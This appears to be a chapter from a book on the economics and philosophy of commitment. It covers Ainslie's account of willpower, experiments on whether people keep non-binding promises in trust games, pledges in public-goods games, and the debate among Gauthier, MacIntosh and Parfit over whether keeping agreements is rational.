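### A bargain among successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks the pattern can sustain itself. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) describes the person at each moment as one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with her later selves. All of them want her to be sober in the long run, but each would like to have a drink herself. If one self gives in, later selves lose confidence that the plan will succeed, and with it their reason to make an effort, though they have no wish to punish her.

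Each choice thus becomes a test case, because the drinker has grounds to expect that she will do on later nights what she does tonight. If she drinks tonight, she therefore risks all her expected sobriety. Ainslie contrasts this with accounts like Bratman's, in which people keep a plan by not reconsidering it. He wants to explain how someone can face the temptation, weigh it again and still refuse.

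A thought experiment by Ainslie's colleague John Monterosso illustrates the role of the test case. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, refusing seems just as pointless, because one cigarette would be harmless. She has a reason to refuse only while her future smoking is still in doubt.

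Ainslie attributes the strength of this motive to the way people discount delayed rewards. He argues from experiments on people and animals that a reward's value is proportional to 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Value drops steeply at first and then levels off, so distant rewards keep more of their value than they would at a constant discount rate. Suppose a reward of 10 is worth 1 when it is 10 days away. Four such rewards, arriving after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, are together worth 2.15 on Ainslie's curve but only 1.11 at a constant rate. A person who sees the whole series at stake therefore has much more reason to be patient.

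In an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that he cites, students chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, five times, several days apart. Far more of them waited for the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at once. A third group chose freely each time, but the experimenters told them that today's choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students were more patient than those who chose freely without being told this, but less patient than those who made all five choices at once.

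Rats also become more patient when one choice settles three rewards, so choosing in bundles does not depend on culture or on thinking about oneself. But the rats' choice fixed what followed, while the students in the third group were given only a suggestion. The third group's result is the one that supports Ainslie's account of willpower, and he concedes that direct evidence for this account is hard to get. He defends it partly on the grounds that it is simpler than the alternatives.

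### When the belief makes itself true

In the example of the task that costs 6 and brings 8, much depends on exactly what the person believes. Suppose the task comes up every week, with no known end. To someone with a b of 0.5, today's task is worth −2, and each future one is worth 1 from today's standpoint.

If she believes that she will do the next three tasks if she does this one, and none of them if she doesn't, then doing it is worth −2 + 3 = 1. She does it, and next week she has the same reason to do it again, so her belief comes true. If she believes that she will never do the tasks, today's is worth −2, so she skips it, and this belief comes true too. As with the two farmers, both trust and distrust can be self-sustaining.

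But if she believes that she will do the later tasks whatever happens today, she also sees today's task as worth −2 and skips it. Next week she reasons the same way. Her belief about the later tasks is the naive person's belief and the angel's second message, and it is false. Confidence in her resolve helps her keep it only if a lapse would damage that confidence. A weak binder who thinks of her commitment as a fixed fact about herself loses the incentive that might have kept her to it.

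O'Donoghue and Rabin's person has an obvious reply to Ainslie, which is to give in today and start the series next week. Ainslie agrees that temptation works mostly through such excuses, and that a bare resolution is not enough. On his view, people hold out best when a clear line makes any exception stand out. He points out that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics do, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep their weight down for long. Nobody can give up eating altogether, so a dieter can always argue about where the line is. (Hunger may explain some of the difference too.)

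He applies this reasoning to Alcoholics Anonymous and similar groups, which tell members to admit that they are helpless against their addiction. This admission helps members commit to sobriety, even though it sounds like giving up. A drinker who believes that she cannot control her exceptions will not allow herself one, because every drink puts her whole sobriety at stake.

The same logic can hold between strangers. Imagine a hitchhiker who breaks down every year and always meets a new driver, who can tell whether he is sincere but knows nothing of his past. He goes on believing his own promises as long as he pays each time. If he cheats once and realizes he can't rely on his own promises, he can no longer promise sincerely, and the next driver will be able to tell. His belief in himself therefore serves the same purpose as a reputation, and if he cares enough about future years, he has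 the same reason to pay as Hume's farmer had to return the help each year.

This works only if he would treat a lapse as evidence of how he will behave in future. If he explains each lapse away as an exception, he can cheat every driver and still be sincere each time he promises to pay. There is also nothing to restrain him on a last journey, or on the only one he will ever make, unless he treats it as a test of how he will behave in other matters. Ainslie thinks people do this with their strongest commitments, which they experience as traits of character, such as not being the kind of person who cheats a friend. A man who sees himself that way has more than 1 unit to lose by keeping the driver's money, provided he still sees himself that way at the cash machine.

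## Promises in laboratory trust games

Someone who would never cheat a friend may be willing to cheat a stranger they will never meet again. Economists can test this by letting strangers make promises that nobody will enforce and counting how many keep them. Most later work builds on Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006), which reports an experiment with students in Santa Barbara, California.

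Each first mover had an anonymous partner on the other side of a large classroom. She could stay out, which gave them $5 each, or go in and let him choose. He could take $14 and leave her nothing, or roll a die. If he rolled, he got $10, and she got $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case she got nothing. A roll therefore paid her $10 on average.

Charness and Dufwenberg's game is the exchange game with a die added to hide the second mover's choice. A first mover who received nothing could not tell whether the second mover had cheated her or rolled a 1, so he had no reputation to protect. He also chose before learning whether she had opted in, so they recorded a decision from every second mover.

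In some sessions nobody could send a message. In others, the second mover could write whatever he liked on a sheet of paper before play, and the experimenters passed it to his partner. Charness and Dufwenberg also tried letting only first movers write, and raising the payoff for staying out to $7, which makes going in less attractive.

| Payoff for staying out | Who could write | First movers who went in | Second movers who rolled | Pairs in which both did |
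|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | Second mover | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | First mover | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Second mover | 47% | 49% | 31% |

If everyone cared only about money and reasoned backward from the last move, every percentage in the table would be zero. Many second movers rolled even when nobody could send messages, and many more rolled when they could send messages themselves. Messages from first movers made no significant difference, so contact alone does not explain the increase.

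Of the 91 second movers who could send a message, 48 promised to roll, and 38 of those (79 per cent) did. Of the 43 who made no promise, only 14 (33 per cent) rolled. One promiser wrote, "I have no way of assuring you that I will roll," and then rolled, while another broke his promise and took the $14.

Part of this gap may come from sorting, since people who already meant to roll had good reason to say so. But the chance to write also raised the overall share who rolled, from 34 to 57 per cent across the two payoff versions. If promises had only revealed who was going to roll anyway, that share would have stayed the same.

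First movers could reasonably rely on these promises. When staying out paid $5, a first mover who cared only about her average winnings did better by going in if the chance of a roll was above 50 per cent, and 75 per cent of promisers rolled. When staying out paid $7, the chance had to be above 70 per cent, and 83 per cent of promisers rolled, compared with 16 per cent of those who made no promise.

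In case the students had worried about what the experimenters would think of them, other researchers repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure that hid each person's choices from the experimenters too. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Charness and Dufwenberg recorded what second movers wrote and did, but not what they intended at the time. The ten who broke their promises may have been lying, or may have meant what they said and then changed their minds. Changing their minds would show weak binding if they had also believed that promising settled what they would do. Probably few of them did change their minds, because the session took only about an hour.

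### Guilt and the dislike of breaking one's word

Someone who prefers $14 to $10 and still rolls must expect to lose something else by cheating. The exchange game's payoffs were defined to include everything the players care about. If the payoffs are instead treated as amounts of money, this loss must be subtracted from the payoff for cheating.

Charness and Dufwenberg think the loss is guilt at letting the other person down, which depends on how much he thinks she expects. Let t be the chance that, in his opinion, she gives to his returning the help, and let g be his sensitivity to guilt. In the exchange game she then expects 3t and gets 0 if he cheats, so cheating costs him 3gt in guilt. He returns the help if

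4 − 3gt < 3, or gt > 1/3.

On the rival account, people dislike breaking their word in itself. Cheating after a promise then leaves him with 4 − k, where k is a fixed penalty, whatever she expects. Like any other fixed penalty in this game, k has to exceed 1 to deter cheating.

Either way he has partial binding, with a penalty that needs no court and no witnesses.

Suppose g is 0.5. If he thinks she sees a 50 per cent chance that he will return the help, his guilt from cheating would be 0.75, and he cheats. If he promises, and thinks the promise has raised her estimate to 80 per cent, his guilt would be 1.2, and he returns the help. A promise can therefore become true because she believes it and he knows she does. If he thought she had ignored his promise, he could break it without guilt, but on the rival account he would still lose k. Charness and Dufwenberg give the example of poker, where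 players don't feel guilty about bluffing because nobody expects them to be honest.

If she cares only about her own payoff, she helps only when she thinks the chance of a return is above one third. He can infer this belief from her decision to help, so he will return the help if his g is 1 or more, even if he made no promise.

The two accounts also differ about large stakes. If every payoff in the exchange game were a hundred times larger, guilt would grow in proportion to what she expected, so the same g and t would still be enough, but the fixed cost would have to exceed 100. Second movers in Santa Barbara gave up $4 by rolling, but we don't know from this whether they would have given up $400.

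To look for evidence of guilt, Charness and Dufwenberg asked everyone to guess what the others would do or expect, and rewarded accurate guesses. In the $5 version with messages from second movers, second movers who rolled thought first movers expected 73 per cent of second movers to roll, while those who took the money guessed 45 per cent. But people who have decided to roll may assume that others expect them to, in which case their choice explains their guess. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

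### Switching partners after the promise

A promise normally creates an expectation and commits the promiser at the same time. To separate these effects, Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, paired some people with a partner who had received a promise from someone else.

In his experiment, 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchanged short messages in pairs, over eight rounds with a new partner each time. Most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one member of each pair to choose between the same two options as in Santa Barbara, with euros in place of dollars. The other member had no decision to make. In half of the pairs, before the choice was made, the computer replaced the chooser's partner with someone from another pair. The chooser knew about the switch and could read the messages that the new partner had received. The new partner did not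 know about it, and so expected just as much as before.

If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing expectations, it should not matter who made the promise. The table covers people who had promised to roll. Its last column shows what they thought their partner expected, from 0 (certain not to roll) to 1 (certain to roll).

| Whom they faced | Share who rolled | Expectation they attributed to the partner |
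|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| A new partner who had received someone else's promise | 54% | 0.76 |
| A new partner who had received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

Promisers were 19 percentage points more likely to roll for the person they had promised than for a new partner with a promise from someone else, even though they thought both expected about the same. They also recognised that a new partner with a promise expected more than one without, but this made almost no difference to what they did. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word. He adds that they may still feel guilty when they break it, but about breaking an obligation rather than disappointing an expectation.

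The computer chose at random whom to switch, so sorting cannot explain the 19-point difference. This difference is also a better measure of what a promise adds than the 73 per cent rate of promise-keeping, because over half of promisers rolled even for someone they had promised nothing.

### Changing what the partner expects

The switch removed both the promiser's word to his partner and his role in creating the partner's expectation. A person may feel responsible for an expectation he created but indifferent to one a stranger created. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) therefore left the promise in place and varied how much the partner had reason to expect.

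Their 280 students in Los Angeles played a version in which the second mover first wrote to his partner, who then decided whether to stay out, which gave them $2 each. If she went in, a random device determined whether he could pay her anything. The chance that he could was 5/6 with a reliable device and 1/6 with an unreliable one. Both players learned which device they had, but only he learned, before choosing how much to pay, whether he could pay. If he could, he chose an amount from $0 to $12 in steps of $3, and each step cost him $1.

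A second mover could be equally able to keep the same promise whether their partner expected a lot or very little. On average, promisers thought their partners expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. When they could pay, they gave an average of $7.08 and $6.48, respectively.

The difference of 60 cents is statistically significant and supports a role for expectations, but it is small. What promisers thought their partners expected changed by $5.90, so each dollar of that change produced a difference of about ten cents.

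Among people who had made no promise, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore propose "conditional guilt aversion", in which people feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations only if they have made her a promise. This would also explain Vanberg's result, because the people he switched had promised their new partners nothing. But the students chose whether to promise, and those who did may already have been more prone to guilt. Of the 104 people whose sensitivity to guilt Ederer and Stremitzer could estimate, just under half showed none.

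Each student in this experiment chose for both devices, which may have suggested to them that they should treat the two differently. According to Ederer and Stremitzer, Mischkowski and colleagues had earlier found similar results when different people faced each device. In *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (2019), Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer later identified three motives for keeping promises, including a sense of duty that does not depend on what the other person expects.

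A person with both motives returns the help in the exchange game if k + 3gt is greater than 1. Suppose his aversion to breaking his word, k, is 0.6, his g is 0.2, and he thinks she gives him an 80 per cent chance of returning the help. Guilt adds 0.48, which brings the total to 1.08, so he keeps his promise, though neither motive alone would have been enough.

### Which promises work

The wording of a promise may matter. Ederer and Stremitzer mention a later experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg in which second movers could send only prewritten messages, and these bare promises had small effects. Whether someone receives the message also seems to matter. Ismayilov and Potters found that second movers were more trustworthy when the experimenters delivered their message, whether or not it contained a promise. In a 2019 experiment by Schwartz, Spires and Young, commitments that people made only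 to themselves did not reliably increase cooperation.

*The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 3,003 Americans in chains of five. Each player in turn could take or pass. Taking ended the game and gave the taker 10 points in the first position, 20 in the second and so on up to 50, while everyone else got 5. If all five passed, each got 30. A selfish last player would take 50 over 30, so by backward induction, if all players are selfish and expect the others to be, the first player takes immediately.

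In some chains, every player after the first had to promise the previous player either to pass or to take. This raised the share of players who passed from 61 to 69 per cent and the chance of a complete chain from 7.2 to 14.6 per cent. When promising was optional, 60 per cent promised to pass and 29 per cent said nothing. Passing did not increase significantly in these chains.

Players who promised to pass kept their word about equally often whether they had to send a message (78 per cent) or could stay silent (81 per cent). Casal and colleagues suggest that requiring a message worked by drawing promises from people who would otherwise have avoided making one. If these people had not cared about keeping their word, the share of kept promises should have fallen further.

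Casal and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, by Sally in 1995 and Balliet in 2010, as evidence that communication in general also raises cooperation in social dilemmas. Balliet found talking face to face particularly effective.

### Small temptations and mistaken expectations

The temptations in all these experiments were small. In Santa Barbara, a second mover gained $4 by cheating. In Vanberg's experiment the second mover gained €4, but the experimenters paid out only one round in eight, so cheating in any one round was worth 50 cents on average. The last player in the chains of five gave up 20 points, worth £1, by passing. People who keep promises when the gain from cheating is this small may break them when it is as large as the price of a house, especially if what deters them from breaking a promise does not grow with the stakes.

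People deciding whether to trust a promise also often misjudge it, usually by underestimating how likely it is to be kept. In the chains of five, players who received a promise to pass put the chance that the sender would pass at 66 to 70 per cent, but 78 to 82 per cent of these senders did.

The gap was wider in Los Angeles. With the reliable device, people who had received a promise expected a partner who could pay to give them about a third of the full $12, while promisers who could pay gave 59 per cent of it. Promisers thought their partners expected 72 per cent, so any guilt they felt was based on an overestimate of what their partners expected.

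When second movers in Santa Barbara could write messages, first movers underestimated how many of them would roll in the $5 version and overestimated it in the $7 version. They guessed 59 per cent in the $5 version, where 67 per cent rolled, and 57 per cent in the $7 version, where 49 per cent did. These guesses covered all second movers, including those who had promised nothing, so they do not show how much each first mover trusted the promise she received. But 8 of the 24 first movers who received a promise in the $7 version stayed out and took $7, although most of the second movers they turned away would have kept their word and going in would have brought $8.33 on average.

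### Pledges to a group

In a two-person exchange, only the second mover has to bind himself. A group that pays for something everyone will share has a harder problem, because each member can leave the cost to the rest. Psychologists and economists study this problem with public-goods games. In the version that Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues used in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (2001), five players each have 50 tokens, and every token a player puts into a common account pays one third of a token to each of the five. If all five contribute everything, each ends up with about 83 tokens. If only one does, she ends up with about 17 and the others with about 67 each.

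In *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, Chen and Komorita (1994) let players pledge a contribution before making it. Pledges increased cooperation, and the size of the increase depended on how much commitment they required. Kurzban and colleagues describe two of the conditions. Players contributed up to 73 per cent of what they had when a pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, and 36 per cent when it bound only the player who made it.

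Both kinds of pledge were enforceable, so their effects depended on whom they bound. A player who binds only herself makes an unconditional commitment, which the others can exploit. If her pledge also binds everyone else to the same amount, she cannot end up contributing alone. Chen and Komorita see the choice of what to pledge as a second dilemma, and argue that members can coordinate their expectations only if a pledge carries some degree of commitment.

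People can also reduce the risk by committing a little at a time. In Schelling's example, two donors are each willing to give the Red Cross a large sum if the other does too, so they take turns giving small amounts. Kurzban and colleagues tested a similar process by giving players 90 seconds in each round to adjust their contributions while watching everyone else's. Some groups could only raise their contributions, so every token was a binding commitment. Other groups could also lower theirs, so no contribution was binding until the round ended. Over ten rounds, contributions fell in the groups that could lower them and held fairly steady in the groups that could not, though the overall difference between the two was not statistically significant.

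Being able to commit does not always help. In the experiments in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers could make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation suffered when they could publicly commit to an action. Committing to an act rather than to a rule for responding to the other player may again have left people open to exploitation. *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Goeschl and Soldà, 2024) describes earlier findings on whether non-binding pledges help as inconclusive, and compares such pledges to the national contributions that countries announce under the Paris climate agreement.

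### Paying to show commitment

People sometimes pay to show that they mean to cooperate. In the first experiment in *Social metacognition drives willingness to commit* (2023), 48 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could give up money to signal their intentions to the other player. They were more willing to pay when they felt less sure what the other player would do. In a second experiment, 31 people committed more often when the researchers made the other players harder to predict.

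Someone who pays to signal good faith is not necessarily reliable. Suppose the second mover in the exchange game can burn money in advance to show good faith, and the first mover will help only if he does. Her help is worth 2 to an honest man, who gets 3 instead of 1, and 3 to a cheat, who gets 4 instead of 1. If the signal cost 2.5, only cheats would buy it.

Casal and colleagues charged players in some chains 5 points (25 pence) to send a promise. The share who promised to pass fell from 60 to 27 per cent, and cooperation was no higher than in chains without promises. Players who paid kept their promises about as often as those who promised for free (82 and 81 per cent), and players who received a paid promise were no more likely to pass. An honest second mover would do better to deposit 2.5 than to burn it, because he would get the deposit back.

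## Gauthier's cooperators, bound by a disposition

People who have no contract or deposit to show may still reveal what kind of person they are. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, used this to argue that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements even when they would gain by breaking them. He was answering the Foole in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who accepts that an agreement may be worth making but asks why he should then keep it.

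Gauthier compares two kinds of people, neither of whom needs to care about anybody else. A straightforward maximiser takes every gain open to him, so he keeps an agreement only when doing so benefits him. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she takes to be like herself, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would.

His test case is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. With the exchange game's payoffs, if the other player cooperates with probability x, cooperating is worth 3x on average and defecting 3x + 1, so the straightforward maximiser always defects. As Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, the constrained maximiser instead asks whether cooperating will bring her more than the 1 unit she would get if nobody cooperated, so she cooperates when x is above 1/3. She knows that each time she cooperates, she gets 1 unit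 less on average than she would by defecting.

### When constraint pays

Suppose first that everyone can see which kind everyone else is. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from every partner, because nobody will cooperate with him. A constrained maximiser gets 3 from partners of her own kind and 1 from the rest. If a share r of the population is constrained, she averages 1 + 2r, so she does better than a straightforward maximiser whenever anyone else is constrained, and equally well when nobody is.

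Gauthier assumes that real people are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. His payoffs are 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u″ for mutual cooperation, u′ for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Let p be the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained person mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained person and is exploited.

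A constrained maximiser can expect u′ unless one of two things happens. With probability rp she meets another constrained person and they recognise each other, which gains her u″ − u′. With probability (1 − r)q she meets a straightforward maximiser who exploits her, which loses her u′. Her average is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser can also expect u′, plus a gain of 1 − u′ whenever he exploits a constrained person, which happens with probability rq. His average is

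u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint therefore pays when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

If u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, this simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. When half the population is constrained, constrained people must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. When only one person in ten is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11. The exchange game's payoffs, divided by 4 to fit the same scale, lower the threshold to 1 + 1/(2r), which is 2 when half the population is constrained.

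To see how well constrained people would have to read others, suppose they each judge everyone they meet correctly with probability a, independently of each other. Then p is a² and q is 1 − a. If half the population is constrained, a must be at least 0.79 for the first set of payoffs and 0.73 for the exchange game's. The functional decision theorist in the desert needed his driver to be right only 60 per cent of the time, because he never pays without getting his ride, whereas a constrained maximiser may cooperate and get nothing.

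The condition assumes that when two constrained people fail to recognise each other, both defect. In practice, only one of them might recognise the other, and so cooperate while the other defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) refines the argument to allow for such accidental exploitation.

Weak binders are a more serious problem, because constrained people may be taken in by their sincerity, as the driver in the desert was. In a population that is half constrained, with p at 2/3, q at 1/5 and the first set of payoffs, constrained people average 0.411 and straightforward maximisers 0.400. Suppose that a tenth of the population, all former straightforward maximisers, come to believe sincerely that they are constrained but still defect when the time comes. If constrained people trust them as often as they trust each other, the constrained average falls to 0.396, below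 that of the remaining straightforward maximisers, while the weak binders average 0.556.

### Everyone else is choosing too

The condition takes the share of constrained people as given. In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), Gauthier explained why this can be a mistake. He distinguished parametric choice, in which the chooser's circumstances are fixed, from strategic choice, in which they include other people responding to the chooser. Suppose, for example, that Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian will not be there. Her choice is parametric if Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, but strategic if he will go only if he expects to find her there.

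Mintoff objects that Gauthier treats cooperating as a strategic choice but the choice of a disposition as a parametric one, though the same people are making both. Franssen similarly concludes that the argument applies only to a single actor joining a population of people who follow simple rules and do not choose rationally. Gauthier called the choice of a disposition a mere device for showing which disposition is best to have, but that still depends on r, the share of people who are already constrained. With p at 2/3 and q at 1/5, constraint is the better disposition only if r is above 43 per cent. People therefore have reason to become constrained when r is above that figure and to give up constraint when it is below. Like the two farmers who meet every year, such a population can settle into general trust or general distrust, and Gauthier's argument does not explain how it would get from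 one to the other.

Two constrained people who can read each other perfectly may still fail to cooperate. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, and each knows this about the other, so they may both cooperate or both keep waiting for a sign that the other will. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would remove the deadlock, but the definition would be circular. Mintoff discusses a repair by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, in which each checks whether the other would return help if the other were moving second, which she can identify independently. The exchange game has no deadlock because the second mover already knows what the first has done.

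### What kind of binding a disposition is

Gauthier's constrained maximiser gives up a gain she could take, and Gauthier insists that she does so freely and rationally. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) doubts that Gauthier can maintain both claims, and finds two accounts of her disposition in Gauthier's book.

On one reading, the disposition is a mechanism, such as a hard-wired trait, a strong habit or a compulsion that a hypnotist has implanted. It makes the agent cooperate with people who have the same mechanism, whatever she would prefer at the time. This is strong binding, and it fits Gauthier's talk of constraint. But MacIntosh argues that the mechanism only causes her cooperation. Although she had good reason to install it, she is no longer choosing when it operates.

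On the other account, she has changed what she wants. She now prefers, for its own sake, to cooperate with people who share this preference, and this matters more to her than the gain from cheating them. Cooperating is then voluntary and rational in the ordinary way, because it gets her what she most wants. But nothing constrains her, so she is still a straightforward maximiser. This contradicts Gauthier's claim that constrained maximisation "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

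MacIntosh thinks the second account is right and that Gauthier should accept its consequence. Under that account, the second mover in the exchange game changes his own payoffs. If returning help to someone who trusted him is worth an extra 1.5 to him, he gets 4.5 by returning it and 4 by staying at home. The arithmetic is the same as for a man who dislikes breaking his word, but the second mover has acquired his preference on purpose.

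*Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh, 1991) explains why adopting a new disposition is not enough if preferences stay the same. Suppose the second mover adopts a disposition to return help, and the first mover sees this and helps him. The disposition can now bring him no further benefit, and a disposition to cheat would benefit him more. If it is rational to act on whichever disposition is most beneficial to have, he should switch to that one and cheat. The first mover could foresee this, so she would not have helped him. He could prevent the switch by making his disposition irrevocable, but then he would return her help only because he could not do otherwise.

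A man who has changed his preferences has no such reason to switch back, because losing the new preference would lead him to do something he would now hate to have done. MacIntosh's solution is therefore coherent, provided people can give themselves new preferences because they would be useful. MacIntosh allows that a mechanism may be the only way for those who cannot. A man may also think he has come to care about fair dealing when he has only come to admire it. He is then a weak binder, and he will find this out after the other person has already helped him.

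### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit thought that the hitchhiker should become trustworthy if he could, but denied that this would make it rational to pay. In *Reasons and Persons*, he applied the inference to threats to show that it fails.

Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions from the other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and has made himself a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He uses threats to make the other man his slave. The slave can escape only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats whatever the cost. He acquires this disposition and goes free, because nobody who can see it has any reason to threaten him. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they both die.

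Becoming a threat-ignorer was rational, since it offered almost certain freedom at a small risk. Parfit thinks refusing to hand over the coconut was plainly irrational. If he is right, a disposition worth having can produce irrational acts, so trustworthy acts are not necessarily rational just because trustworthiness is worth having.

Gauthier first replied that refusing was rational, because the man had good reason to acquire the disposition. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier later weakened his view, holding that people should act on a disposition only while they still have reason to believe that acquiring it made their lives go better. This allows the threat-ignorer to hand over the coconut, since he can see that his disposition is about to kill him.

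So Parfit changed the story. In the new version, the man would have died years ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed. Over his whole life, the disposition has done him more good than harm, even if it kills him now. The revised view therefore implies that he should ignore the threat and die over a coconut, even though he is minutes from rescue.

Gauthier could say instead that people should act on a disposition only if having it benefits them when they act. That would save the man on the island. But it would also let anyone break a promise if he can do so quickly and in secret, because being trustworthy helped him while he was making the agreement and is only a burden once the other side has performed. A farmer whose corn is already in the barn could drop the disposition for an afternoon. This is close to MacIntosh's objection, and I think it is a more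 serious problem for Gauthier's book than the coconut case, because it concerns the promises he set out to defend.

Parfit takes his other example from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that these acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy acts now achieve nothing, but they are still rational on Gauthier's view because they come from a disposition that is beneficial to have.

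Parfit thinks the man benefits from being in this state and that his acts are only its unwelcome side effects. Parfit can therefore endorse taking the drug, expect the acts that follow and still call them irrational. The philosopher David Lewis had said much the same about nuclear deterrence, arguing that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it.

Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his view of rationality instead of the standard one, on which an act is rational if it is best for the agent. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's reply that if the standard view is true, Gauthier's conflicting view is false, and if the standard view is false, it does not matter what people should believe according to it. The benefits of believing something are not evidence for it. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about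 rationality, and agreed that the rewards would not make those beliefs true. Parfit concludes that it may be in people's interest to make themselves believe that keeping their promises is rational, but that this belief could be no more than a useful illusion.

### A belief that can make itself reliable

Someone under this illusion differs from an ordinary weak binder, whose belief that he is bound does nothing to bind him. The man Parfit describes believes that keeping a promise is rational, so if he does what he thinks is rational when the time comes, he keeps his promise. In the exchange game he returns the help and gets 3, as he said he would. Parfit would say that he is wrong about rationality, but he correctly predicted what he would do, and the first mover only needs that prediction to be correct.

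This works only if he can acquire the belief and still holds it when he has to act on it, with the gain from cheating in front of him. Parfit points out that it is hard to believe something merely because the belief would be useful, and that a person might need hypnosis or drugs to do it. A man who argued himself into the belief remembers the argument, and may notice at the cash machine that it gave him no evidence that the belief is true. If he gives up the belief there, he was a weak binder. His belief would have been more secure if he had grown up with it and never asked where it came from.

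### Assurances without threats

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, tried to show that the belief is true. He retells Hume's story with himself as the farmer whose crops ripen first. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so neither retaliation by his neighbour nor a bad reputation would harm him. He is a poor liar, and she will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return.

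The best result for him would be to give a sincere assurance, accept her help and then leave for Florida. This can happen if he is a weak binder and changes his mind after giving the assurance. But he cannot plan it, because an assurance he plans to break is not sincere. The best plan he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it.

Gauthier's test is whether a person who keeps an assurance will be better off than if he had given none. In the exchange game, the second mover gets 3 by returning the help and would have got 1 without his promise, so he should return it. A man who promises to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the day to prepare for an important interview, may break his promise, because keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. But a man who offers $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50 must still pay if it is worth $100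 to him. If he felt free to back out of any offer he later thought too generous, nobody could rely on his offers.

Drinking Kavka's toxin passes the same test. Gauthier adds that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into their mouths, if that would win them the money. Deciding to drink it would win the same money without the bad night. He replies to those who call drinking it mad that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

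He also answers the objection that people should merely make themselves believe that keeping an assurance is rational. This objection treats rational action like true belief, as having a standard independent of how anyone reasons. The facts settle whether a belief is true, however useful it is, but Gauthier denies that anything comparable settles whether an act is rational. On his view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. A way of deliberating is rational if using it serves a person's aims best, counting the assurances it allows him to give as well as the acts it recommends. Gauthier claims only that a theory that does not defeat its own aim is better than one that does, not that his opponent contradicts himself. Much of his dispute with Parfit is about whether to accept this standard for rational action. Someone who thinks that an act's rationality depends on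 what can still be gained by it will see no reason to accept it.

Threats fail the test. Suppose two neighbours share a lane and one stops helping to maintain it. The other gets 1 if he keeps it up alone and 0 if nobody does. He threatens to let it go to ruin, and his neighbour ignores him. Carrying out the threat would leave him with 0, when he would have had 1 if he had never made it. So it is irrational to carry it out, and a man who knows this cannot sincerely make the threat. Someone who gives a successful assurance has already benefited by the time he must make a sacrifice, whereas he would have to carry out a threat only after it had failed. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence, and here he withdraws that defence.

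The test also excludes some useful assurances. Suppose exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing, while working alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise. But if his luck is bad, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had made none, so under the test he need not keep it. His neighbour gets 9 by working alone, 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he does not. If he keeps his promise only when his luck is good, the exchange is worth 8 to her on average, so she refuses.

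Gauthier therefore lets people judge a whole policy. The farmer can rationally keep a promise that has turned out badly if his policy of keeping such promises still leaves him better off than having no policy. This also makes some threats rational again. A firm may rationally punish a competitor for cutting prices, at a loss to itself, if its policy of retaliating pays overall. Gauthier still rules out "apocalyptic" threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever have gained.

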